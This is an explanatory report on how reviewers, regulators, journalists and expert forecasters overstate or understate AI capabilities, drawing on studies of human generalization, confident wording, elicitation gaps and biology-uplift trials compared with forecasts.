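# How reviewers, regulators and journalists overstate and understate what AI systems can do

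## What counts as misjudging an AI system's capability

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, write computer code and carry out longer tasks on a computer with little supervision. Their makers release new versions every few weeks or months, and many of the people who must make decisions about them are not specialists. An official may have to decide whether a company can release a system, a hospital or school may have to decide whether to buy one, and a journalist may have to decide how to describe a new result. In this report, a *reviewer* is anyone whose judgement of a system informs a decision or the public.

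A reviewer can overstate or understate what an AI system can do. Either error can do harm, as when a hospital buys a tool that does not work or an agency fails to guard against a real danger. Deciding whether a reviewer has erred requires some agreement on what the reviewer was judging and what to compare that judgement with.

### Capability, tendency, permission and effect

A *capability* is what a system can do under stated conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, defines it similarly but also includes how competently the system does the task. The meaning of a capability claim depends heavily on the conditions. In one study the report cites, AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. The claim that models "know everyday culture" therefore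 can't be judged right or wrong unless it specifies the country.

Nobody observes a capability directly. Evaluators often give a system a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and infer the capability from the score. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, set out what this inference assumes. Most benchmark results implicitly follow classical test theory, which comes from the testing of people and treats an observed score φ as the sum of a true score θ and a random error ε:

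φ = θ + ε

Random errors average out over many questions, so the mean score approaches the true one. For AI systems, Jo and Wilson add terms for the phrasing of the question, settings such as the randomness of the output, and the surrounding instructions. These factors shift scores systematically, so a longer test under the same settings and instructions does not remove their effect.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between claims that a capability is absent, partially present or robustly present. One success disproves absence but gives little support to robust presence, and one failure proves even less. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test items, because a single failure may result from a chance error in generating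 the answer, an ambiguous question or a scoring program that misread the reply.

What a system can do also differs from what it tends to do, which researchers call its *propensity*. A model may be able to write a convincing lie but rarely write one. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) warns that tests often confuse propensity with capability when the situations they use vary in difficulty.

A model's capabilities also differ from what it is permitted to do, because a company can train it to refuse requests that it could fulfil. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, therefore separately scores hazardous knowledge, resistance to adversarial requests and the harmfulness of the answers. The knowledge score alone overstates the risk, because a model may refuse to share hazardous knowledge. A model that refuses most requests may still give usable instructions when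 it does answer, so the resistance score alone understates the risk.

Finally, a system's capability is distinct from its effect in the world, and the two can diverge. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) excludes studies of real-world impact from capability evaluation because they measure how a system's assistance changes outcomes for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which software developers believed that AI was making them more productive, while it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks. That figure measures how people performed with the tool, not how well the tool could have done the same tasks alone.

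### Models, products and tests

The *model* is the trained network, and the *product* is what people use, including filters, tools and any substitute model. A public chat service and a programming assistant with access to a company's files may perform very differently even if they use the same model. A *safeguard* is a measure that stops a product from doing something its model could do, such as a filter that blocks questions about growing a dangerous virus. Some products respond to a blocked request with a *fallback*, passing it to another, usually weaker, model.

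A tester who overlooks a model's safeguards may mistake their effects for the limits of what the model can do. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, agree to give evaluation teams access, where appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree to provide enough engineering support to find refusals that might make the model seem less capable than it is.

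*Elicitation* is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools, time and attempts, to bring out a system's best performance. A tester who lets a model run its own code and try ten times elicits more than one who types a single question. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from computer security. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory error. In a later project, the same model, with better supporting software, exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, but the example is still useful because only the testing changed.

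A *comparison baseline* is what a person could achieve without the system, using other models, the internet or expert help. If a student could find a chemical procedure in a library, the baseline should include library access. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with the system than they would at the comparison baseline. If 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with a system and 20 of 100 complete it without the system, the uplift is ten percentage points. Uplift can also be negative, as it was for the slower programmers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) does not use "uplift" as a primary label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

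Any uplift figure depends on the task and the people. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the procedure should be one that almost nobody in the group without AI can complete. If most of that group succeeds, the experiment cannot detect uplift even where it exists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that state programmes may receive less relative uplift than other users because their baseline skill is already high. It also advises against directly comparing estimates from written benchmarks with those from laboratory work.

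### Overstatement, understatement and the yardstick

An *overstatement* is a judgement that a system can do more than the best available test shows, and an *understatement* is a judgement that it can do less. Suppose the best test of a transcription tool shows that it handles clear speech well but fails in noisy rooms. "It can transcribe any meeting" is then an overstatement, and "it cannot transcribe meetings" is an understatement.

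Even the best available test can underestimate what a system can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests establish only lower bounds on capability. A success shows that the system can do the task, but a failure may only show that the testers did not find the right method. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, applies the same reasoning to harm, treating the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the worst that could occur.

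Tests can also overstate what a system can do. A model may have trained on a benchmark's questions, so part of its score reflects memory. A system can also do well in controlled tests but produce work that needs fixing in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools) that produced functional code, but people had to spend significant effort fixing it before they could use it in a real project.

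The standards used to judge claims about capability also go out of date. In February 2026 the same survey listed mathematics requiring novel insight among the things most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. That entry was obsolete before the year ended. The survey describes such reviews as static snapshots, and it cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. It reported that the best systems succeeded half the time on tasks just over two hours long. At the estimated pace, that length would pass five hours within ten months.

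A judgement can move from one category to another when a better test appears. Whether the reviewer could have known better is a separate question that depends on the tests available at the time.

### Five ways a judgement goes wrong

The sorting of errors into five kinds below is this report's own. The kinds overlap, and a single judgement can contain several.

*Wrong system* means attributing a result to a model that did not produce it. If a product sometimes switches to a weaker model, a reviewer may record that model's poor answer as a failure of the stronger one. Imprecise names cause the same confusion. Carro and colleagues recommend that evaluators identify a system by its name, version and any further training, and describe the settings and tools of the test, but researchers do not always do so. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language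 models in fields such as medicine and law. When a paper gave only a name such as "GPT-4", they had to assume it meant the first release.

*Wrong scope* means judging a whole ability by one task. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers, uses the example of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Solving Olympiad problems does not show that a system has expert mathematical reasoning in general. A reviewer can also understate an ability by dismissing it after one failure. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited state conclusions about "AI" as a category when the researchers had tested particular models.

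*Wrong comparison* means judging a system without checking what other tools can do. An official may learn that a new model explains how to make a toxin and treat this as a new danger, although an older model or a textbook explains it equally well. The official's description of the model is accurate, but the conclusion overstates what the model adds. Comparing a model with an unrealistic baseline, such as a team of experts, understates its benefit to users who have no experts to ask.

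*Weak elicitation* means testing a system with too little effort and treating the result as its limit, which understates what the system can do. Small shortfalls can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of a test with nine shortcomings. If each preserves 95% of performance, about 63% remains (0.95⁹), and if each preserves 90%, about 39% remains. They acknowledge that treating the shortcomings as independent is a simplification. Readers often cannot tell how hard the testers tried. For example, some models can work through intermediate steps before they answer, but only 21.2% of the full-text articles on such models disclose whether this reasoning was turned on.

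*Wrong date* means treating an old result as current. This usually understates capability, because newer systems tend to be stronger. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the model in the median paper scored 10.45 points below the strongest model available at the time of testing on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the later and larger Claude Opus 4.5. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave a date for the tests, and the median gap among 746 papers with a stated date was 3.52 points. Any delay between testing and publication adds to the gap.

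### What reviewers have in front of them

A reviewer without a laboratory usually works from vendor claims, benchmark scores, demonstrations and press reports. Vendor claims tend to be broader than the tests behind them. For example, Stanford HAI cites OpenAI's description of GPT-4 as showing "human-level performance" on graduate exams. Benchmark scores are more specific, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no single, continuously updated synthesis of them, so policymakers have to combine scattered sources. A demonstration proves that a system did something once, under conditions the presenter chose.

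Press reports repeat the faults of their sources and can add to them. Gringras and Salahshoor construct a hypothetical case in which researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small model that was outdated by 2026, on clinical diagnosis without a reasoning mode, tools or web search. The researchers conclude in their abstract that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper prints "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads both sees no false number but wrongly takes the result to cover AI systems in general, including current models and models used with reasoning, tools or web search.

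Two kinds of evidence are better, though a reviewer may have neither. In *external validation*, people other than a product's maker test it on data the maker did not use. A *capability profile* is a dated, task-by-task description of what a system can and cannot do, including the test conditions and the uncertainty.

### What an error rate would require

To measure how often reviewers are wrong, researchers would need a defined set of judgements, such as every purchase of a diagnostic tool by a country's public hospitals in one year. For each judgement, they would need a record of what the reviewer claimed the system could do, made before the outcome was known. They would then have to test each claim on the same version of the system, using methods that bring out its full ability, because a careless test would underestimate what the system can do and make correct judgements look like overstatements.

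In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor defined their set of papers in advance and recorded what the abstracts claimed, but they did not repeat the experiments with stronger models. They state that they do not know whether any given abstract is wrong. Their percentages describe how researchers choose and report models, not how often the abstracts are wrong.

Collections of well-known mistakes fall further short because they don't show how many judgements were made in total. Twenty documented blunders would mean an error rate of 50% among 40 judgements but 0.5% among 4,000. The known cases are also an uneven sample. A hospital may discover through use that a tool it bought was overrated, but it may never learn that a tool it rejected was underrated. The pattern can reverse for dangerous capabilities, since underrating one may lead to a public incident, while overrating one may lead only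 to a restriction that nobody tests. The share of overstatements in such a collection therefore depends heavily on which errors come to light.

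## Experiments on how people judge a system from a few examples

In an experiment, researchers can record what a person believes about a system and then check that belief against what the system does. Participants make small judgements, such as whether a chatbot will get a history question right, and most are members of the public who take part online for a few dollars.

### What one answer leads people to expect

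Someone who tries a chatbot sees it answer a few questions and has to guess how well it would answer others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the *human generalization function*, and they measured it in a survey. Participants first estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name any model, so a model's reputation could not influence the estimates.

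The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks: MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which contains tasks designed to be difficult for language models. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, each with one person's estimates before and after seeing an answer.

In a pilot that paired questions at random, most pairs did not change participants' beliefs. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and showed participants more of those. The full dataset therefore contains many more changes of belief than random pairs would produce. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT's average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, which suggests that people react more readily to failures. If that holds outside the survey, one mistake in a demonstration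 is more likely to change a reviewer's opinion than one success.

### How a better model can do worse in use

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of questions. Let p(x) be the share of the set that question x makes up, and let t(x, f) be 1 if model f answers x correctly and 0 if it does not. The score is then

Σ p(x) t(x, f)

In use, people decide which questions to give a model. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x | f), the share that question x makes up of everything people ask model f:

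Σ h(x | f) t(x, f)

The model affects this second sum in two ways, through what it gets right and through what people believe it will get right.

The paper illustrates the difference with two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The numbers in this table are invented.

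| | Questions | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Single-variable calculus | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Multivariable calculus | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Score on all 100 questions | 100 | 50% | 80% |
| Score on the questions the user chooses | | 50 of 50 (100%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

Model B does at least as well as model A on every question. A user who sees model A fail at calculus gives it only the 50 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The same user sees model B solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do all mathematics and gives it all 100 questions, of which it gets 20 wrong. Model B still gives 30 more right answers than model A, so it is worse in use only if mistakes are harmful enough. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses c points, model A scores 50 and model B scores 80 − 20c, so model B scores lower when c exceeds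 1.5.

Vafa and colleagues prove that people's choices could reverse the order of any two models related in this way, unless one of them gets everything right or everything wrong. To see whether people's beliefs suit real models, they scored eight of them with the formula

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is a person's belief that it will be right, and α is the weight on mistakes. Someone with these priorities uses the model when b is at least α(1 − b), which means when b is at least α/(1 + α). With α = 1 that threshold is 50%, and with α = 99 it is 99%.

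GPT-4, the most capable model in the comparison, scored highest at the 50% threshold, with 0.569 against 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. GPT-4 still led at 90%, but at 99% it came last, with 0.379 against Alpaca's 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, leading them to use the models too widely when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for this reversal is thin. The gap at the 99% threshold is only 0.013, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs are BERT's estimates, and nobody in the survey chose which questions to give a model. The researchers also divide each model's score by the highest score it could have reached. At the 99% threshold, the result therefore reflects how well people foresee a model's mistakes, almost regardless of how many it makes. The scores imply that, on questions GPT-4 got wrong,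 people would put the chance of a right answer at a little over 60% on average, and the same holds for Alpaca.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a model that is very good on average can still be hard to use productively if people cannot tell where it is reliable. It cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks but made it worse on others that looked similar.

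### Judging a machine by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people make such wrong guesses because they assume AI finds the same things hard as they do. They therefore read a failure on an easy task as a sign of low ability in general. This inference works well for judging people, since someone who can't add will rarely solve equations.

The researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 problems from an international mathematics test for schools. It got 82% right, and it did about equally well on the problems that people found easy and the ones they found hard. The 911 participants who predicted its answers expected it to do worse on the harder ones. They lowered their estimate of its chances by about three percentage points for every ten points by which a problem was harder for people.

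In a second experiment, participants repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI should solve a problem, and saw after each choice whether the answer was right. Humans did better on the easy problems (78% against 66%), and the AI did better on the hard ones (66% against 23%). After 60 choices, 34% of the participants who worked with a humanlike chatbot still picked the AI for both kinds, compared with 15% of those who saw the AI as a neutral "black box". The researchers had set the success rates to make this overuse likely, so the 34% doesn't indicate how common the error is elsewhere.

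The same habit can make people understate a system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real errors by Dewey, a parenting chatbot whose answers are mostly useful. Half saw errors that a person might make, and half saw stranger errors that other parents had rated as equally useless. If someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable error, while advice on baby food is a strange one. Participants could then choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. Of those who saw the understandable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones.

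People also tend to expect an AI system's different abilities to be closely related. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants held this expectation even after they had seen evidence against it. Employers can generalize in a similar way. In a survey of German tax firms reported in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), some respondents learned how far AI could automate the work of tax advisors and auditors, and then raised their estimates for tax clerks and assistants as well. That may have been reasonable, because the jobs overlap.

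### What people hear before they try a system

Reviewers often read a description of a product before they use it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how long such a description affects opinions. They gave each of 162 people in the United States one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A web page first gave the model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants saw an accurate page, a third saw one describing a stronger model than the one they would use, and a third saw one describing a weaker model. Everyone then used their model for three tasks: recreating a picture with an image generator, writing a message to apply for a sales job and inventing funny acronyms.

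Before working with their model, participants who had read about a stronger model rated theirs more highly than those who had read about a weaker one. The difference was 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and ease of use, and 0.66 for perceived intelligence, where the averages were 5.46 and 4.79 on a seven-point scale. Working with the model narrowed the gap but did not close it. What participants had read had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which improved with the model's real capability.

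Changes in participants' opinions had little to do with the quality of their work. The standardized coefficients were −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence, neither statistically significant. The changes were much more strongly related to whether the model had met expectations (0.47 and 0.50). The lack of a link to quality is less certain than the effect of the description, because GPT-5 graded the work and its grades agreed only modestly with those of human raters, who also agreed only modestly with one another. Such noisy grades can hide a real relationship. For a buyer who tries a product after a sales presentation, an hour of use may not cancel out the presentation's effect.

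Humanlike language seems to matter less than claims about ability. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 815 people each read one of several sets of articles. One set described how models "think" and make decisions, and another described the same technology in terms of mechanisms and patterns. The evidence favoured no effect of the wording on 12 of 13 measures of opinion and was inconclusive on the other. Articles about catastrophic risks did change some views, for example by lowering readers' confidence in safety testing.

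The questions were about broad topics, such as responsibility for harm and whether AI will match doctors in 10 to 20 years, so the answers are weak evidence of how people judge a particular system. This may also be why the result differs from Dreyfuss and Raux's, who changed a chatbot's appearance and wording while people were using it.

### Confident wording

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and people use the explanation's tone to judge whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, which users normally don't see. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's confidence was higher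 for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants were more confident in the right one only 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

On multiple-choice questions, participants mostly overstated the models' accuracy. The size of the error depends partly on the questions used. The researchers deliberately included many that the models answered with low confidence, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right.

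The researchers also had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure", and varied the explanations' length. Confident wording and longer explanations both raised participants' estimates, although the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were more accurate. They selected these cases from existing data, so it is not yet known how well the method works in a product.

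Later experiments also find that signs of confidence or authority affect people's judgements:

- In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), bilingual participants answered difficult trivia questions with an AI system's help. They relied on confidently worded answers between 55% and 79% of the time, depending on the language.
- In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's stated certainty was high. This effect was larger than the effect of the advice being correct, though both were small in absolute terms. The type of explanation made no difference.
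- Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot. Citations made the students trust its answers more, but the students did not feel a need to check them.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that participants with access to AI advice were less willing to withhold judgement, even when the stakes were high. Access to the advice also reduced their accuracy by 17 percentage points at low stakes and about 11 points at high stakes.

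*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), however, describes a case in which people wrongly dismissed a confident system. People can also underrate a system after working with it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI recommended "over 21" or "under 21". It was right 73% of the time when it recommended "over 21" and 80% when it recommended "under 21", but participants' average estimates were 65% and 58%. Those who received extra information gave higher estimates, 71% and 62%, but hardly changed how they used the recommendations.

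### Whether practice helps

Some errors persist or grow as people use AI more. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people on short tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medalist. People expected a chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task on average. It saved 7.5 seconds, a saving too small to distinguish from chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, people with the chatbot took ten seconds longer than people without it.

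These participants overstated how much time the chatbot saved, not what it could do. The chatbot can add 27 and 56, but typing the request takes longer than doing the sum. In one of the studies, people randomly assigned to use AI on two tasks were then less likely to think that further tasks would be faster without it. They chose to use AI 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for people who had started without it.

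*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that participants overestimated how closely an AI's choices about risk, waiting and sharing money would match their own. Here too, those with more experience of AI did not make significantly smaller errors.

### Judges, doctors and journalists

Professional reviewers know their own field and answer for their decisions, so they may judge differently from paid volunteers. The evidence on doctors suggests that experts do not always use a capable system well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group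 with conventional resources. The physicians may have trusted the model too little or been less skilled at prompting it than the researchers were, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

Doctors may also prefer a familiar tool. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, covers an experiment on remote consultations for strep throat. Average trust was 4.95 for a well-known scoring rule and about 4.6 for AI, even though the AI's recommendations were always correct. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, an interview study, doctors gained confidence in a tool when its results matched their readings. Checking for agreement is a poor way to find out where a tool is better than its user. Some doctors were also reassured by a briefing on the tool's measured accuracy, which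 is better evidence if the test was sound.

Journalists sometimes accept flawed work from AI tools. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) examined short news videos that student and professional journalists made with an AI tool. The researchers attributed 11 of the 15 major problems in the finished videos to the AI, most often an overly positive tone. The journalists had left these problems in even though the work was in their own area of expertise.

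*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, warns of both systematic distrust of AI and excessive reliance on it among judges. It also notes that judges are hard to compare with algorithms, because experiments that give both the same information are unrealistic and fair comparisons are difficult in studies of real courts. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 said they felt unprepared to make policy decisions about AI. The surveys asked for opinions and did not test whether officials could judge a system correctly.

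### Which findings hold for newer models

Many of these experiments used models that were old by late 2026. This matters less for findings about how people reason than for findings about how often they are wrong. People may still treat a mistake on an easy task as a sign of general weakness, whichever model makes it, but whether they are right depends on the model's strengths and weaknesses, which change with each release.

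The effect of an advance description has the most recent support, since Morabito and colleagues included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. Steyvers and colleagues found the effects of confident wording first with GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and then with a small version of GPT-4o on a different kind of question. The newest model in Vafa and colleagues' comparison was GPT-4. Dreyfuss and Raux also found that people's predictions were inaccurate, but they used the weaker ChatGPT 3.5. Their results therefore do not show whether the most capable models still mislead people most when mistakes have serious consequences.

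The experiments also used quiz questions, which have one right answer and take a minute to judge, so the results may not apply to a hospital or an agency that can consult colleagues, ask for test results and take months to decide. Vafa and colleagues showed each participant only one answer before asking for a revised estimate. They note that people might generalize differently from several answers, and that how they generalize may change as they come to understand language models better.

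## Expert forecasts checked against measured results

Forecasters write down what they expect before anyone knows the result, so their errors are easier to measure than most. They can also spend days looking up evidence, unlike a survey participant with a minute for each question, and many of them are specialists. Several research groups have compared forecasts about AI with what happened. The forecasters underestimated how well AI systems would do on benchmarks and overestimated how much the systems would help people in practice.

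### Forecasts of benchmark results

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about risks such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions.

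By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that participants had given to four AI results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
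| Score reached on MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecast can be sound even if it gave a low probability to something that happened, since events with a 9% chance occur about one time in eleven. Four such events are harder to attribute to luck. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance that all four would occur, and the experts' about 2 in 1,000. But the results are not independent, because a general advance in language models raises every score, so the table may reflect one large surprise about the pace of progress rather than four separate ones.

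The same participants overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts predicted faster change than the superforecasters on all six of these questions, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture.

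A later study found a similar error in forecasts about AI in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected an AI system to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in virology experiments, only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

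The error affected the experts' estimates of danger. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system matched the virologists. By the experts' own reasoning, then, the risk was several times higher than their main estimate. That reasoning assumes that a model that scores well on troubleshooting questions would help someone trying to make a virus.

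### A laboratory trial with novices

In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site tested whether language models help beginners with real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group, then came to the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

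The participants received goals and equipment but no instructions, so they had to find out how to do each task and which materials to request. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, included o3, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. Three of the trial's five tasks (growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed a core sequence that represents how someone might build a virus from its genetic code.

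Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Hong and colleagues publish differences and ratios for the individual tasks, from which most of the success rates below follow by arithmetic:

| Task | With language models | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes with a pipette | 81.8% | 77.6% | +4.2 (−8.6 to +16.9) |
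| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.6 (−1.8 to +28.1) |
| Joining DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to +9.2) |
| Producing the virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | +6.3 (−5.2 to +17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | +3.8 (−5.6 to +13.4) |
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) |

Every interval includes zero, so the trial did not establish a benefit on any single outcome in the full group. Cell growth came closest to showing one. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell growth, compared with 62.5% of those without. This difference was statistically significant, but the researchers made several such comparisons and did not adjust for how many they made.

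Other measures favour the models. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group reached that stage. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, the researchers estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Their data suggest a modest benefit but do not rule out a small harm.

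### What forecasters expected of the trial

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to predict the results before they came out. The median predictions for the core sequence were as follows, with the biosecurity experts between the other two groups.

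| | Internet only | With language models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.3 |
| Measured result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest to both success rates, and virologists were furthest away. The groups were small and none of the differences between them was statistically significant, but the groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues drew from the data.

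The virologists erred mostly by overestimating how many beginners would succeed without AI. They expected 30% to complete the sequence with the internet alone, more than four times the actual share. They also expected the smallest relative gain from AI. Their medians imply a success rate 1.3 times as high with AI, close to the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for a typical task, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. (A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what each person expected.) If a reviewer asks a virologist how dangerous a chatbot is, the answer may therefore depend mainly on how hard the virologist thinks laboratory work is.

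Whether the trial contradicts the forecasts also depends on the measure. The median forecasts imply a gain of 15 percentage points, well above the confidence interval's upper limit of 6.9. As a ratio, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecast 2.3. The trial is strong evidence against the prediction that a quarter of novices would succeed with AI, but weak evidence against the prediction that AI would double their chances.

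After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Biology on a computer

Language models helped novices much more in a study that involved no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

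Novices using models also beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this does not show that a novice with a chatbot knows more than a virologist. The sample was also small, and only ten of the participants did all the written and multiple-choice tasks.

The two studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain why the gain was fourfold on a computer but perhaps only 1.4 times in the laboratory. The tasks and participants also differed, and some participants in the computer study had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them.

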